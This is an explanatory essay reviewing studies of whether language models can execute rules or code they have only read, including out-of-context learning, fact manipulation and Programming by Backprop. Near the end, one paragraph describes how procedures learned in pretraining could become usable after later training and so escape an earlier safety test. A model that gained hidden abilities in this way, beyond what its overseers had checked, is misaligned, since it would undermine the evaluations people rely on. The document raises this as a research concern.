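*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on several tasks designed to test them. It attributes the successes others had reported to their choice of case studies. This criticism applies to the Java binary search and the JavaScript slope function, since a striking document near the top of a ranking proves little by itself. It applies less to the correlations, which cover all 5 million documents. The retraining results also show that the scores can identify documents that matter.

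Another reason to be cautious about the rankings is that the two Command R models' influence scores were only weakly correlated, even though the models had the same pretraining data. The correlation averaged 0.03 when they answered the same slope questions and was 0.19 when they gave the identical answer about the capital of Belgium. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models learn from more abstractly related documents, in line with what Grosse and colleagues found. That may be partly right, but noisy estimates would also produce low correlations. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. If that holds for Command R, noise probably explains much of the disagreement.

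*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and its design would also suit procedures. It separates sentences that directly show a grammatical pattern from those that provide only indirect evidence for it. To check the influence estimates, the researchers trained 270 models with different groups of data removed, which was feasible because the models had only 67 million weights each. Removing whole groups also avoids the problem of duplicated data, where each copy seems unimportant because the other is still there. The study warns that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy.

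For slopes, the equivalent would be training one set of small models without worked slope calculations, another without the formulae and code, and a third without either. If the first set could still calculate slopes, those models would have learned the procedure from descriptions, with help from whatever arithmetic they learned elsewhere. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a larger model might succeed.

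Sorting the documents would be difficult too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used hand-written filters to find the direct evidence. Textbook pages often put a solved example straight after a formula, so a filter for slopes would have to split pages, and the model could learn the procedure from any examples the filter missed rather than from the formula.

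## What models learn from reading a description and nothing else

Fine-tuning a model on an invented rule ensures that it hasn't already seen worked examples of that rule. Models trained only on the text of a rule often repeat it almost perfectly but still fail to follow it. This is unsurprising, because such training measures only how well the model predicts the text.

### What training on a definition rewards

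Suppose a model is training on the code for Tarn and has just read `return 3 * x -`. The next token is 4. Even an expert programmer couldn't work out that number from the rest of the text, because someone made it up. The model can lower its loss on that token only by remembering that a 4 comes next, and knowing what the line does would not help.

Misreading the line would not raise the loss either. Two copies of a model could both memorise the definition, with one treating `//` as dividing and dropping the remainder and the other as dividing and rounding up. Both would give the same probability to every token of the definition, so their loss on it would be the same. But the first would answer 12 for Tarn(11), and the second would answer 13.

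Training also almost stops changing the weights once the model knows the text, even though further changes might have connected the definition to its use. For each token, training raises the score of the correct choice in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that choice. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

This changes if the line "Tarn(10) = 26" follows the definition on the same page. A model that can apply the definition will then predict 26 better than one that can't, so applying it lowers the loss. Pretraining data contain many pages like this, which is presumably part of how models learn to follow definitions.

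A bare definition can still help as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the definition and the answers. Let g_d be the gradient of the declarative loss and g_e the gradient of the execution loss. A training step of size η on the definition moves the weights by −η g_d, which changes the execution loss by about

−η (g_d · g_e).

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its loss on the definition is g_d = (2, 1), and the learning rate is η = 0.01. If the gradient of its execution loss is g_e = (1, 1), the dot product of the two gradients is 3, and one training step on the definition lowers the execution loss by about 0.03. If g_e = (1, −2), the dot product is 0, and the execution loss stays about the same. The model learns the definition equally well in both cases. Whether it also learns to use the definition depends on how closely the two gradients align, which depends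 on what the model learned earlier.

### Chatbots known only from descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with seven invented chatbots. Each had a name and a one-sentence description, for example that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion weights) on the descriptions, then gave it questions addressed to a named chatbot and checked whether the reply fitted the description. The training data contained no replies from these chatbots, and the prompts did not describe what each one did. In the replies the researchers sampled, the model never recited the description first.

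Training on 300 copies of each description had almost no effect. Accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding 50 worked examples for each of three *other* chatbots raised it to 37%, but the examples had no effect without the paraphrases.

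An average of 17% over seven chatbots could come mostly from one of them. Quokka gives the same reply to everything, "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", so a model that learned only Quokka would average 14%. GPT-3's results with paraphrases and the extra examples were very uneven:

| What the chatbot does | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Gives one fixed sentence | 100% |
| Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
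| Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Names the sentiment of a text | 10% |
| Picks out a name from the input | 10% |
| Answers in German | 0% |
| Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Average accuracy ranged from 5% to 42% across seven prompt formats, and the format used in the extra worked examples gave the highest accuracy.

A harder version required models to combine information from two documents. One stated that a company called Latent made Pangolin, the other that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9%. Scores on most tasks were close to zero, but with one prompt the GPT-3 models answered in German more than half the time. Berglund and colleagues argue that the models must have combined the two documents to do this, which seems right, since the prompt was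 in English and did not name Pangolin.

The models learned to state a description much more easily than to act on it. Even the smallest could eventually describe what each chatbot did when the question was reworded, but they improved far less at behaving that way.

### A trait and a procedure

Answering in German means doing the same thing for every question, and GPT-3 could already write German, so the description only had to attach a new name to a known ability. Giving calling codes or antonyms depends on the input, but these tasks were also familiar, and a country's name is a strong hint about which task to do. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that familiar tasks make the lack of examples less of an obstacle, and suggest new tasks as a harder test.

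To carry out the Tarn procedure, the model would have to store a test, two branches and their constants, and a mistake in any of these would make the answers wrong for half of all inputs. Partial learning is also less useful for Tarn than for Pangolin. A weak link between Pangolin and German produces German some of the time, which is partly correct, but a weak link between Tarn and the number 7 produces nothing useful.

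Another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments shows how much even a weak link between description and behavior can matter. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot data, then used reinforcement learning on prompts asking Pangolin for a film review. A cheerful review received a reward of up to 1, and a review in German received 10 more. After 500 updates, the model trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time. A copy trained without those descriptions never received the larger reward.

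Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes gives. In the main test, LLaMA-7B had answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time, which was probably often enough for reinforcement learning to start working. If reading Tarn's definition produced an occasional correct answer, rewards might strengthen those answers too, but each rewarded answer would then be a worked example.

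### Facts that models can recite but not use

"Pangolin answers in German" is a short fact about a name, so experiments on facts help explain these results. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they could check that a model could recall a fact before testing whether it could use it. The models they chose could give nearly everyone's birth date and about 98% of people's university subjects.

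The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions that required one simple operation on a fact, such as whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. For other questions they gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary score from 0 to 99, which the models had to learn. These are the results for people whose biographies the model had read but about whom it had seen no such questions, after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 others:

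| Question | Guessing | Answering directly | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people's subjects scores higher? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models cannot efficiently perform even a single operation on a stored fact without writing the fact down first. The top row supports this less strongly, since the model did learn to classify months. But it needed far more practice than a task with only twelve months should take, and it still scored just 75.9% after practicing on 10,000 people. The results for subjects are much stronger evidence, because the model did barely better than guessing even after practicing on 50,000 people.

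When a model wrote the fact first and then used it (recall then execute), both steps worked well, and nearly all its remaining mistakes came from recalling the fact incorrectly. In one test it wrote the correct month 91% of the time. If it always classified a correct month correctly and guessed otherwise, it would score 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5, or 95.5%. It scored 94.2%.

Practice at writing the fact first did not improve direct answers. Half of the training questions included the written fact, but the accuracy of direct answers to the questions about subjects stayed about the same.

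GPT-4 showed similar failures in 2023. It could give the birth dates of a set of real people with 99% accuracy but did little better than chance (52.3%) at comparing the dates of those born between 1900 and 1910. A model that reasons before answering would now normally write both dates down before comparing them, but the finding still applies when a model has to answer at once.

Despite these results, a model may still be able to do Tarn's first step, telling odd from even, when it answers directly. In Tarn(11), the number 11 is in the prompt, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 can tell whether the sum of two small numbers in a prompt is even without writing the sum. The difficulty is with information the model has to retrieve from its weights, which for Tarn is the rule itself.

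### The same text in the prompt

A model might fail to use a fact because the inference is too hard for it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same texts either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. In one set, which used nonsense words, the model should infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp.

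Putting the data in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on it. The difference was largest on a set of invented celebrities. The fine-tuning data gave each name before its description, while the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the whole data set in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while choosing at random among the four names would have given 25%, so it had learned something misleading. In training, other celebrities' names had sometimes come after their descriptions, and the model chose those names regardless of the question. Its low score therefore reflects this strong habit as well as a failure to make the inference. The gap was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. On a larger set of connected facts about 110 categories, fine-tuning alone gave above-chance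 results on reversed statements, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a procedure. They invented "derivatoids", rules for transforming expressions that resemble taking a derivative, and tested combinations of rules that were not in the training data. Prompting again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there was little training data. This test is closer to Tarn than the celebrities are, but it measures whether a model can recombine rules, not whether it can carry out a rule it has only seen described.

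The researchers closed most of the gap by putting the training texts in a prompt, asking a model to write out reversals and other inferences, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did as well as or better than a model given the texts in its prompt. This fits the argument about the loss, because training on the new data rewards the inferences directly. For Tarn, the same method would mean having a model work out cases from the definition and then training on them. That may be a good way to teach Tarn, but the model would be learning from examples it wrote itself instead of from a description.

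### Learning which definitions to use

Earlier training can change how much a model learns from a definition. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed this with invented aliases for famous people. A definition might state that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings.

The first stage of fine-tuning used definitions of aliases, together with questions and answers about them. One tag marked reliable definitions, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Under the other tag, the answers never fitted the person named. The second stage used only definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, whichever tag they carried.

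The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically clear. The researchers call it *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training in the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second.

The model had essentially identical losses on the two groups of definitions but made more use of one group, so a low loss on a definition shows very little about whether the model can use it.

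Krasheninnikov and colleagues also measured the gradient alignment described earlier. Before the second stage, the gradient of a new definition aligned more closely with the gradients of its questions if the definition had the reliable tag. The first stage had apparently changed the model so that learning such a definition also improved its answers. Why this happens is less clear. Training on larger batches, which should weaken the tendency of gradients to align, did weaken the effect, but it also made the model worse at everything else.

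When the researchers asked the model directly who was behind an alias, it did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen in the first stage. This doesn't fit the idea that the model had simply learned which tag to trust, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

Their definitions supply facts rather than procedures. In the version closest to a procedure, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the model had to say whether that number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was still there, though weak. But the model had already practised checking lists in the first stage, so the new definition only gave it a value to look for, whereas Tarn's definition would have to supply the steps.

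In the second stage, training did not reward the model for being able to answer questions. Cook and colleagues call this kind of learning *latent learning*, a term from other work by Lampinen. The model learns something that its current training does not reward but that a later task needs.

Latent learning can also go from cases to a rule. Treutlein and others (2024) trained models on a function's inputs and outputs, and the models could then state the function. For Tarn, that would mean training on cases such as Tarn(10) = 26 and then asking for the definition. The loss rewards correct answers, and the ability to state the rule is a by-product. This is evidence that models can connect a rule with its behaviour across separate training documents, but it doesn't show that they can work out cases from a stated rule.

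### Moving a memory to another layer

When a model has stored a fact but can't use it, researchers can look inside the network for the point where the process fails. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does this with facts from biomedical and academic databases rather than procedures like Tarn. In the main task, the model learns two facts and then has to combine them. For example, it learns which gene is active in the embryo and which drug targets that gene, and then has to name the drug that targets the gene active in the embryo.

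A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. Dai and colleagues copied the numbers for the key word in the question, here "embryo", from one layer into another and let the model finish its answer. They call this *self-patching*. It adds no new information, so if the answer becomes correct, the model must already have contained the information it needed.

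These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, after it had learned 1,000 facts:

| Condition | Correct | Settings tried per question |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling single facts | 99.7% | 1 |
| Two-step questions, no intervention | 11.4% | 1 |
| Two-step questions, asked to reason in steps | 28.8% | 1 |
| Numbers copied from an unrelated question | 18.4% | 36 |
| Numbers copied from another of its own layers | 54.2% | 1,296 |

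Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts, but that they don't reach the middle layers, where it combines them. The most effective copies went into the middle layers, from either early or late ones. When the researchers followed single facts through training, they often found a copy that corrected the answer as soon as the model had memorised the facts, several rounds of training before it could answer without one. In many cases it never learned to answer without one. The researchers attribute this to the loss being close to zero after memorisation, so that it no longer changes the weights much.

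The 54.2% is an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts a question as solved if any of the 1,296 pairs of layers gives the right answer. The comparison with unrelated questions allowed only 36 attempts per question, so the extra attempts could explain some of the difference between 18.4% and 54.2%.

The figure for reasoning in steps is puzzlingly low. A model that recalls single facts with 99.7% accuracy should recall two in a row correctly about 99% of the time if it works through the right questions. The researchers had trained the model to give short answers and counted any reply without the label "Answer:" as wrong, so it may have failed to lay out the steps or to follow the format. The result probably understates how much written steps could help.

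Dai and colleagues tested the explanation more fairly by changing the training. They added a second loss that pulls the activations in a middle layer towards those in a later one, using one fixed pair of layers and no intervention at test time. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 13.2% to 15.7% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. Applying the same loss to the words before the key word made no difference, so the effect depends on where the loss is applied.

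The direction seems to matter less. In a pilot, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. If the problem were only that facts become available too late, the second change should not have helped. Perhaps both changes helped because they made the layers more alike, which lets a later layer use whatever an earlier one produced. The model still got more than four in five two-step questions wrong, so the wrong location is at most part of the problem.

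### When reading has been enough

Training on descriptions alone has worked best when the texts varied. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on one version of each biography correctly answered 9.7% of simple questions about people's details, while those trained on five versions with the sentences shuffled answered 96.6%. Cook and colleagues also found it essential to vary the prompts that led to each definition. Repeating a fixed text seems to tie the information to that exact wording.

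Word order also matters, as Grosse and colleagues found with influence functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six arrangements of tag, alias and person, and the model did very poorly in the three where the alias came after the person. The description doesn't have to make up most of the training data. When Berglund and colleagues made ordinary web text 80% of their fine-tuning data, accuracy fell only modestly.

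All these successes involved facts or familiar abilities. For new procedures, Cook and colleagues found that models that read source code had negligible to low accuracy unless they had also practised on other functions. This result and the identical losses in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment support the view that reading alone doesn't connect a text to the behaviour it describes. If so, more copies of Tarn's definition won't help, but practice in turning other definitions into answers might.

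Since varied wording helps, the problem may simply be that the model has stored the text but doesn't recall it when asked the question. Poor recall can't fully explain the chatbot results, because the smallest models could say what each chatbot did but still failed to do it. Those models may have been unable to do the task at all, since Berglund and colleagues found that small models also did worse when the instruction was in the prompt.

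Allen-Zhu and Li's results are the best evidence that the problem is one of access, meaning that the model retrieves the information but can't compute with it until it is written out. Their models went from near-chance to near-perfect on subject scores just by writing the subjects down. If this explanation is right, a model that has memorised Tarn's definition will fail when it answers directly and succeed once it has written the definition out.

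A tester could separate these explanations by asking one model for four things: the definition of Tarn, Tarn(11) with the definition in the prompt, Tarn(11) after writing the definition from memory, and Tarn(11) without writing anything first. A model that can't produce the definition has a recall problem, and one that fails with the definition in the prompt can't execute it. If only the direct answer is wrong, the model probably can't access the definition without writing it out. A model might also recite the definition and follow it correctly when told to, but not do so when simply asked for Tarn(11). Training on other procedures could teach that model to combine the two steps unprompted.

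## Training models to carry out procedures they have only read

Programming by Backprop (PBB) gives a model this kind of practice. It is named after *backpropagation*, the algorithm that works out how each weight should change at a training step. Cook and colleagues ask whether training a language model on source code can program the model, just as loading source code into a computer programs the computer. The model learns how descriptions turn into behaviour from procedures paired with solved cases, and separately learns new procedures from their text alone.

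The first version of the work, from 2025, used Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It defined PBB as the ability to produce a program's outputs after training only on its source code. The revised version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights and a second kind of task. Cook and colleagues now call PBB a training regime, which is more accurate because the models in both versions were also trained on solved cases of other functions.

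### Two losses in two orders

PBB trains a model on both the declarative loss and the execution loss for one group of procedures, the practised group, and on only the declarative loss for a second, read-only group. It then tests whether the model can execute the read-only procedures.

Suppose that Blaankle, which doubles a number and takes the absolute value, is in the practised group and Tarn is in the read-only group. Cook and colleagues compare two curricula, *proactive* and *retroactive*, with a single mixture of all the data:

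| Training | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Blaankle's code and solved cases | Tarn's code |
| Retroactive | Blaankle's code and Tarn's code | Blaankle's solved cases |
| Single mixture | Blaankle's code and solved cases, Tarn's code | None |

In the first stage of the proactive curriculum, the model learns to answer requests for the code of about a hundred functions and questions about their outputs. For example, a question might ask for Blaankle(−7), which is 14. In the second stage, the model learns to answer requests for the code of another function, Tarn, but never sees Tarn applied to a number. The tester then asks for Tarn(11).

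In the retroactive curriculum, the model first learns to write out the code for both functions, then practises Blaankle and the rest of the practised group. When the tester asks for Tarn(11), the model has learned a lot about using definitions, but only after it finished reading Tarn's definition.

If practice comes before the model trains on Tarn's definition, it can change how the model learns that definition, much as implicit meta-learning did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments. A gradient step that lowers Tarn's declarative loss could then also lower its execution loss. If practice comes afterward, the model does not train on Tarn again, so practice can help only by teaching it a general way to use definitions it has already stored.

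The single mixture contains the same material as the two-stage proactive curriculum. In the 2025 experiments with Llama's 8B model, it needed more copies of each read-only definition to come close to the curriculum's accuracy. Cook and colleagues suggest that the early steps on those definitions are wasted because the model has not yet learned how code relates to outputs. The order therefore makes learning more efficient but isn't strictly necessary.

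### Storing a program or compiling it

Cook and colleagues compare PBB with *partial evaluation*, a technique for specialising a program when part of its input is known in advance. Suppose a function power(x, n) uses a loop to multiply n copies of x. If n is always 3, a partial evaluator can replace the function with cube(x) = x × x × x, which needs neither n nor the loop.

The same technique works on an interpreter, a program U that takes source code s and an input x and returns the output:

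U(s, x) = y.

Fixing s produces a new program, U_s, that needs only the input:

U_s(x) = y.

A model with Tarn's code in its prompt resembles U, and training on the code is meant to fix s.

How far the analogy holds depends on how the model uses what it has learned. A partial evaluator does as much of the computation as it can before the input arrives. For example, suppose a function Blork applies Blaankle and then Tarn. If Blaankle doubles its input, Tarn always receives an even number and never uses its odd branch, so Blork(x) can in principle be reduced to 6|x| − 4 in advance. A model that recalls both definitions and follows them line by line has stored the program without specialising itself to run it.

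A correct partial evaluator also guarantees that the new program gives the same outputs as the old one, but PBB does not, and Cook and colleagues describe the programming as noisy.

### A hundred functions to practise, a hundred to read

The invented functions combine loops and conditions with operations such as addition, whole-number division, remainders and absolute values. Each takes a whole number from −50 to 49. Cook and colleagues define a function's length as the largest number of operations it performs on any of these inputs, and their data set contains equal numbers of functions of each length. In the main experiment, they put 100 functions in each group.

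In the revised version, each practised function came with 30 executions, and the researchers used 20 prompt templates to vary the requests for code. The 2025 version used 90 solved word problems for each practised function and 30 differently worded copies of each definition, and training made one pass through the data. The solved problems included either just the answer or worked steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps after seeing the function and the correct answer, so the smaller models learned from a stronger model's explanations.

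The second stage of the 2025 version also included 1,000 examples from a set of general maths questions and answers. The researchers found this essential, because training on code alone damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. These examples were unrelated to the read-only functions, but they still trained the model to answer questions while it read.

After the full proactive curriculum, Qwen3-14B gave the correct output 37% of the time for functions it had only read. It scored low after either stage alone. The first stage exposes the model to the question format but not to Tarn, so the low score after that stage makes guessing or leading questions an unlikely explanation for the 37%. With only the second stage, the model has read Tarn but has not practised using code in this way, and its low score supports the view that reading a definition seldom teaches a model to use it.

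An average of 37% could mean that the model has learned 37 functions perfectly and 63 not at all, in which case it has procedural knowledge of 37 functions. It could also mean that the model gets every function right about a third of the time, and so arguably has procedural knowledge of none. Or the model may have learned only one branch of many functions. Breaking down the average by function and branch would distinguish these possibilities.

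Such differences also affect how precise the average is. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 10 questions about 100 functions, for 16,000 answers in all. If those answers were independent, a score of 37% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the model got all the answers about a function right or all of them wrong, the sample would effectively contain only 100 items, and the standard error would be about 4.8 points. Because of limited computing power, the researchers trained each model only once per condition, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

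Larger models learned more from reading. Among the Llama models, the 8B version trained on 100 functions did about as well on unpractised functions as the 1B version trained on 800. Giving the 3B model more solved cases for each practised function also improved its performance on functions for which it had seen no solved cases. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general from practice than the answers to particular functions.

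The inputs range only from −50 to 49, so correct answers don't show whether the model could apply the same function to 48,213. But the negative inputs can reveal whether the model follows Python's exact rules. For example, −7 // 2 is −4 in Python because the operator rounds down, whereas dropping the remainder gives −3. Errors like this would show that the model had recalled the code but misread an operator.

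### With and without written steps

The Llama models did better when they wrote out their steps, and their accuracy then fell more slowly as functions got longer. The formula for accumulating errors helps interpret this if it also includes the probability r that the model recalls the definition correctly. With accuracy p per operation, the model gets a function with L operations right with probability

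r × pᴸ.

Suppose a model recalls a procedure with probability r and then carries out each of its L steps correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps. Its accuracy is then r × p^L. With r = 0.9 and L = 8, accuracy is 83% if p is 0.99 but only 25% if p is 0.85. If accuracy falls more slowly with length when the model writes out the steps, that suggests writing them mainly improves p. If poor recall were the only problem and didn't depend on length, accuracy would be low but the same at every length.

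Recall probably depends on length, because functions with more operations usually have more code to remember. Loops can help separate recall from execution. A two-line loop that runs ten times performs many operations, while a long chain of conditions may perform only a few on any one input. If the model does worse on the loop, the main problem is execution, but if it does worse on the chain, the problem is more likely to be recalling the definition.

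Success with a chain of thought is easy to explain as the model recalling Tarn's code and then executing it, since it has learned to produce the code on request and has practised working through other functions step by step. This saves the user from supplying the definition, but it is a modest form of learning.

Direct answering is a harder test. To answer Tarn(11) directly, a model has to use the rule, choose the odd branch, divide and add before it produces its first token. The 1B model gave few or no correct answers this way, but the 3B and 8B models gave some, especially for short functions. Allen-Zhu and Li's models usually failed when they had to compute directly with a stored fact, even after extensive practice. The Llama models are much larger and their pretraining included far more code, and either difference could explain why they did better. The Llama models may still have retrieved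 the definition internally.

### Combining two functions

The 2025 version also included functions defined as one invented function applied to the output of another. The definition of Blork, for example, would name Blaankle and Tarn without repeating their code. To work out Blork(−5), the model has to recall that Blork uses these two functions, apply Blaankle to get 10, then apply Tarn to get 26. If it recalls each of the three definitions correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will recall all three only 51% of the time, and it could still make mistakes in the arithmetic.

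The Llama models couldn't do this when they answered directly, but they sometimes succeeded with a chain of thought. GPT-4o had some success answering directly and did much better with a chain of thought. All the models were less accurate when the combined function was longer.

GPT-4o's direct answers are the most surprising result in the paper, because the model has to find and use several separately learned definitions without writing out intermediate steps. The result is hard to verify, because Cook and colleagues could use GPT-4o only through OpenAI's interface, and they acknowledge that it may have done extra computation they couldn't see. The same result from a model with public weights would be better evidence.

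Blork's outputs follow the formula 6|x| − 4, which is shorter than the procedure that defines Blork. A model that had seen any solved cases could have learned this formula and answered correctly without learning to combine functions. In the experiment, the composite functions appeared only as code, so the models had no solved cases from which to infer a formula.

### Code and prose

The 8B Llama model learned much more from Python than from English descriptions. The English description of Blaankle, one of the procedures, was that it takes a value, doubles it, and returns the absolute value of the result. The researchers consider the Python and English versions equivalent in meaning, so they suggest that the structure of code makes a procedure easier to learn.

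They also suggest that the emphasis on code in the model's pretraining could explain the result. A model that has read many Python functions next to their outputs has had a lot of practice at connecting the two. It has probably seen far fewer prose definitions of numerical functions followed by exact results. The experiment can't separate the effect of the notation from that of this earlier practice. Researchers could do so by pretraining small models on equal amounts of code and prose, each with the same number of worked cases, and repeating the comparison.

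Part of the difference may also come from long prose descriptions being hard to follow. Blaankle is simple in either form, but a function with a loop inside a condition is awkward to describe in English. Prose can also be less exact. "Halve it and ignore any remainder" doesn't specify how to round half of −7, whereas `//` does. Testing the model with each version in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from following the description and how much from learning it.

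Berglund and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, but Cook and colleagues only needed to vary the request and introduction around the code. This suggests that variety helps mainly by making the definition easier to retrieve from different questions, and that the model can learn what a procedure does from a single version of it.

PBB works better with code than with prose, which limits its use at present because most rules that people want models to follow, such as company policies and medical guidelines, exist only in prose. Cook and colleagues propose that developers might train models on ethical principles written in a symbolic form, but they have not tested this. Most of the difficulty in translating a principle such as "be honest" into code would be deciding what counts as honesty in every case.

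### Practising after reading

In the retroactive curriculum, reinforcement learning worked much better than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct worked solutions. Supervised fine-tuning mostly failed to improve accuracy on the read-only functions. Even Llama's 1B model, after practising with reinforcement learning, did better than the 8B model that had practised with supervised fine-tuning.

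The researchers used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same question, here six, and each answer receives a reward r. In the usual version, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of six answers about Blaankle are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0, the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.41 and the wrong ones about −0.71. If all six are wrong, every answer has an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from that question.

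If the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly, about 26% of groups will contain at least one correct answer. With a 1% chance, only about 6% will. Reading the practised functions' code in the first stage must have given the models enough ability for this process to start.

Both training methods used 90 answers for each practised function, so the comparison was reasonably fair in that respect. The supervised models learned from written solutions, while the models trained with GRPO saw only 15 questions but wrote six answers to each.

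One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. GPT-4o's worked solutions may use steps that the smaller model would not have taken, and the smaller model can learn to imitate them without learning to recall the code it has stored. When the model writes its own solutions, those that begin by recalling the right definition should succeed more often, so training strengthens recall, which would then carry over to Tarn.

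The researchers also tested DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. It did considerably better than supervised fine-tuning but worse than GRPO. They conclude that models benefit both from seeing wrong answers and from learning from their own current attempts. They made this comparison only with the 8B model, so it doesn't show how much each factor matters at other sizes.

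Supervised practice worked when it came before the reading but mostly failed when it came after. If practice taught only a general habit of recalling definitions and following them, the order should have made little difference, so this is some evidence that early practice changes how a model learns later definitions. Supervised training on Blaankle may instead partly overwrite what the model had stored about Tarn, while reinforcement learning overwrites less of it. Asking each model for Tarn's definition at the end of training would help decide between these explanations.

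Retroactive learning also matters for safety. A model may have read instructions in pretraining that it cannot yet carry out, so a developer who tests it then would find nothing wrong. Later practice on harmless procedures could make those instructions usable, even if no new training text mentions them. The experiments show that this can happen with short arithmetic functions, not with long or dangerous procedures, but they are a reason to test a model again after any training that improves its general ability to follow rules.

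### Familiar programming problems

The researchers also used 702 problems from Leetcode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They chose 500 for practice and 100 for reading only. GPT-4o turned each problem into 20 questions about particular inputs, and the researchers ran the published solutions to get the correct answers.

After only the first stage of the proactive curriculum, Llama's 8B model did much better on the problems it had not practised. It improved further after reading the source code for those problems in the second stage. This is weaker evidence than the result with invented functions, because Leetcode solutions are widely available online and the model had almost certainly seen them in pretraining. The first stage may have helped it use procedures it already knew, in which case the second stage only reinforced what it had learned in pretraining.

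The names and stories in these questions can also reveal the procedure. For example, a model doesn't need to recall a particular function to answer a question about finding the longest word in a list, because the wording makes the task clear.

In the retroactive curriculum, the 3B and 8B Llama models improved much more during reinforcement learning than the 1B model, but these models could already answer some of the questions. In the revised version, the curriculum helped little on Leetcode, so its success with invented functions may not extend to ordinary programming problems, perhaps because reading helps less when a model has already seen the code.

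### Ciphers with uneven examples

The cipher experiment tested whether practice in one area helps with procedures in another. GPT-4o first practised on Leetcode functions and then read the source code for three invented ciphers, named Alice, Bob and Kevin. Each was a variation on a historical cipher:

- Alice moves each letter forward by a fixed shift plus the letter's position in the message. With a shift of 3, and counting positions from 0, "cab" becomes "feg".
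- Bob replaces each letter with its opposite in an alphabet that starts at a different letter.
- Kevin uses a key word. Each letter of the key gives a number, which Kevin adds to the message letter if it is even and subtracts if it is odd.

GPT-4o scored zero on these ciphers before training and reached reasonable accuracy after reading their code. The fine-tuning data included Leetcode functions with their outputs but no worked examples of any cipher, so it is unlikely that the practised and read-only groups simply shared a branch or a formula. But GPT-4o had surely seen ordinary ciphers in pretraining, and may have needed to learn only what was unusual about the new ones.

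The researchers then compared training on code with training on examples that use some shifts much more often than others. McCoy and colleagues had found that models decode common shifts better than rare ones. To imitate this imbalance, Cook and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on solved encryptions whose shifts followed a normal distribution with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2. About 95% of such shifts lie between 9 and 17, and a shift of 3 would almost never occur.

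The copy trained on code, which describes every shift equally, had much more even accuracy across shifts. The copy trained on examples was more accurate on its best shifts, where it had plenty of practice. The two methods could complement each other, but the experiment didn't test them together.

Both copies, even the one trained on code, were more accurate at very small and very large shifts. The researchers attribute this to the encrypted letters being close to the original ones in the alphabet. A system that followed the rule perfectly would be equally accurate at every shift. The model seems to have learned the general procedure but to carry out some of its steps more accurately than others.

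This experiment used only GPT-4o. Llama's 8B model couldn't encrypt text accurately with these ciphers even after training on many examples, so its failure is weak evidence about learning from code.

### Grammars

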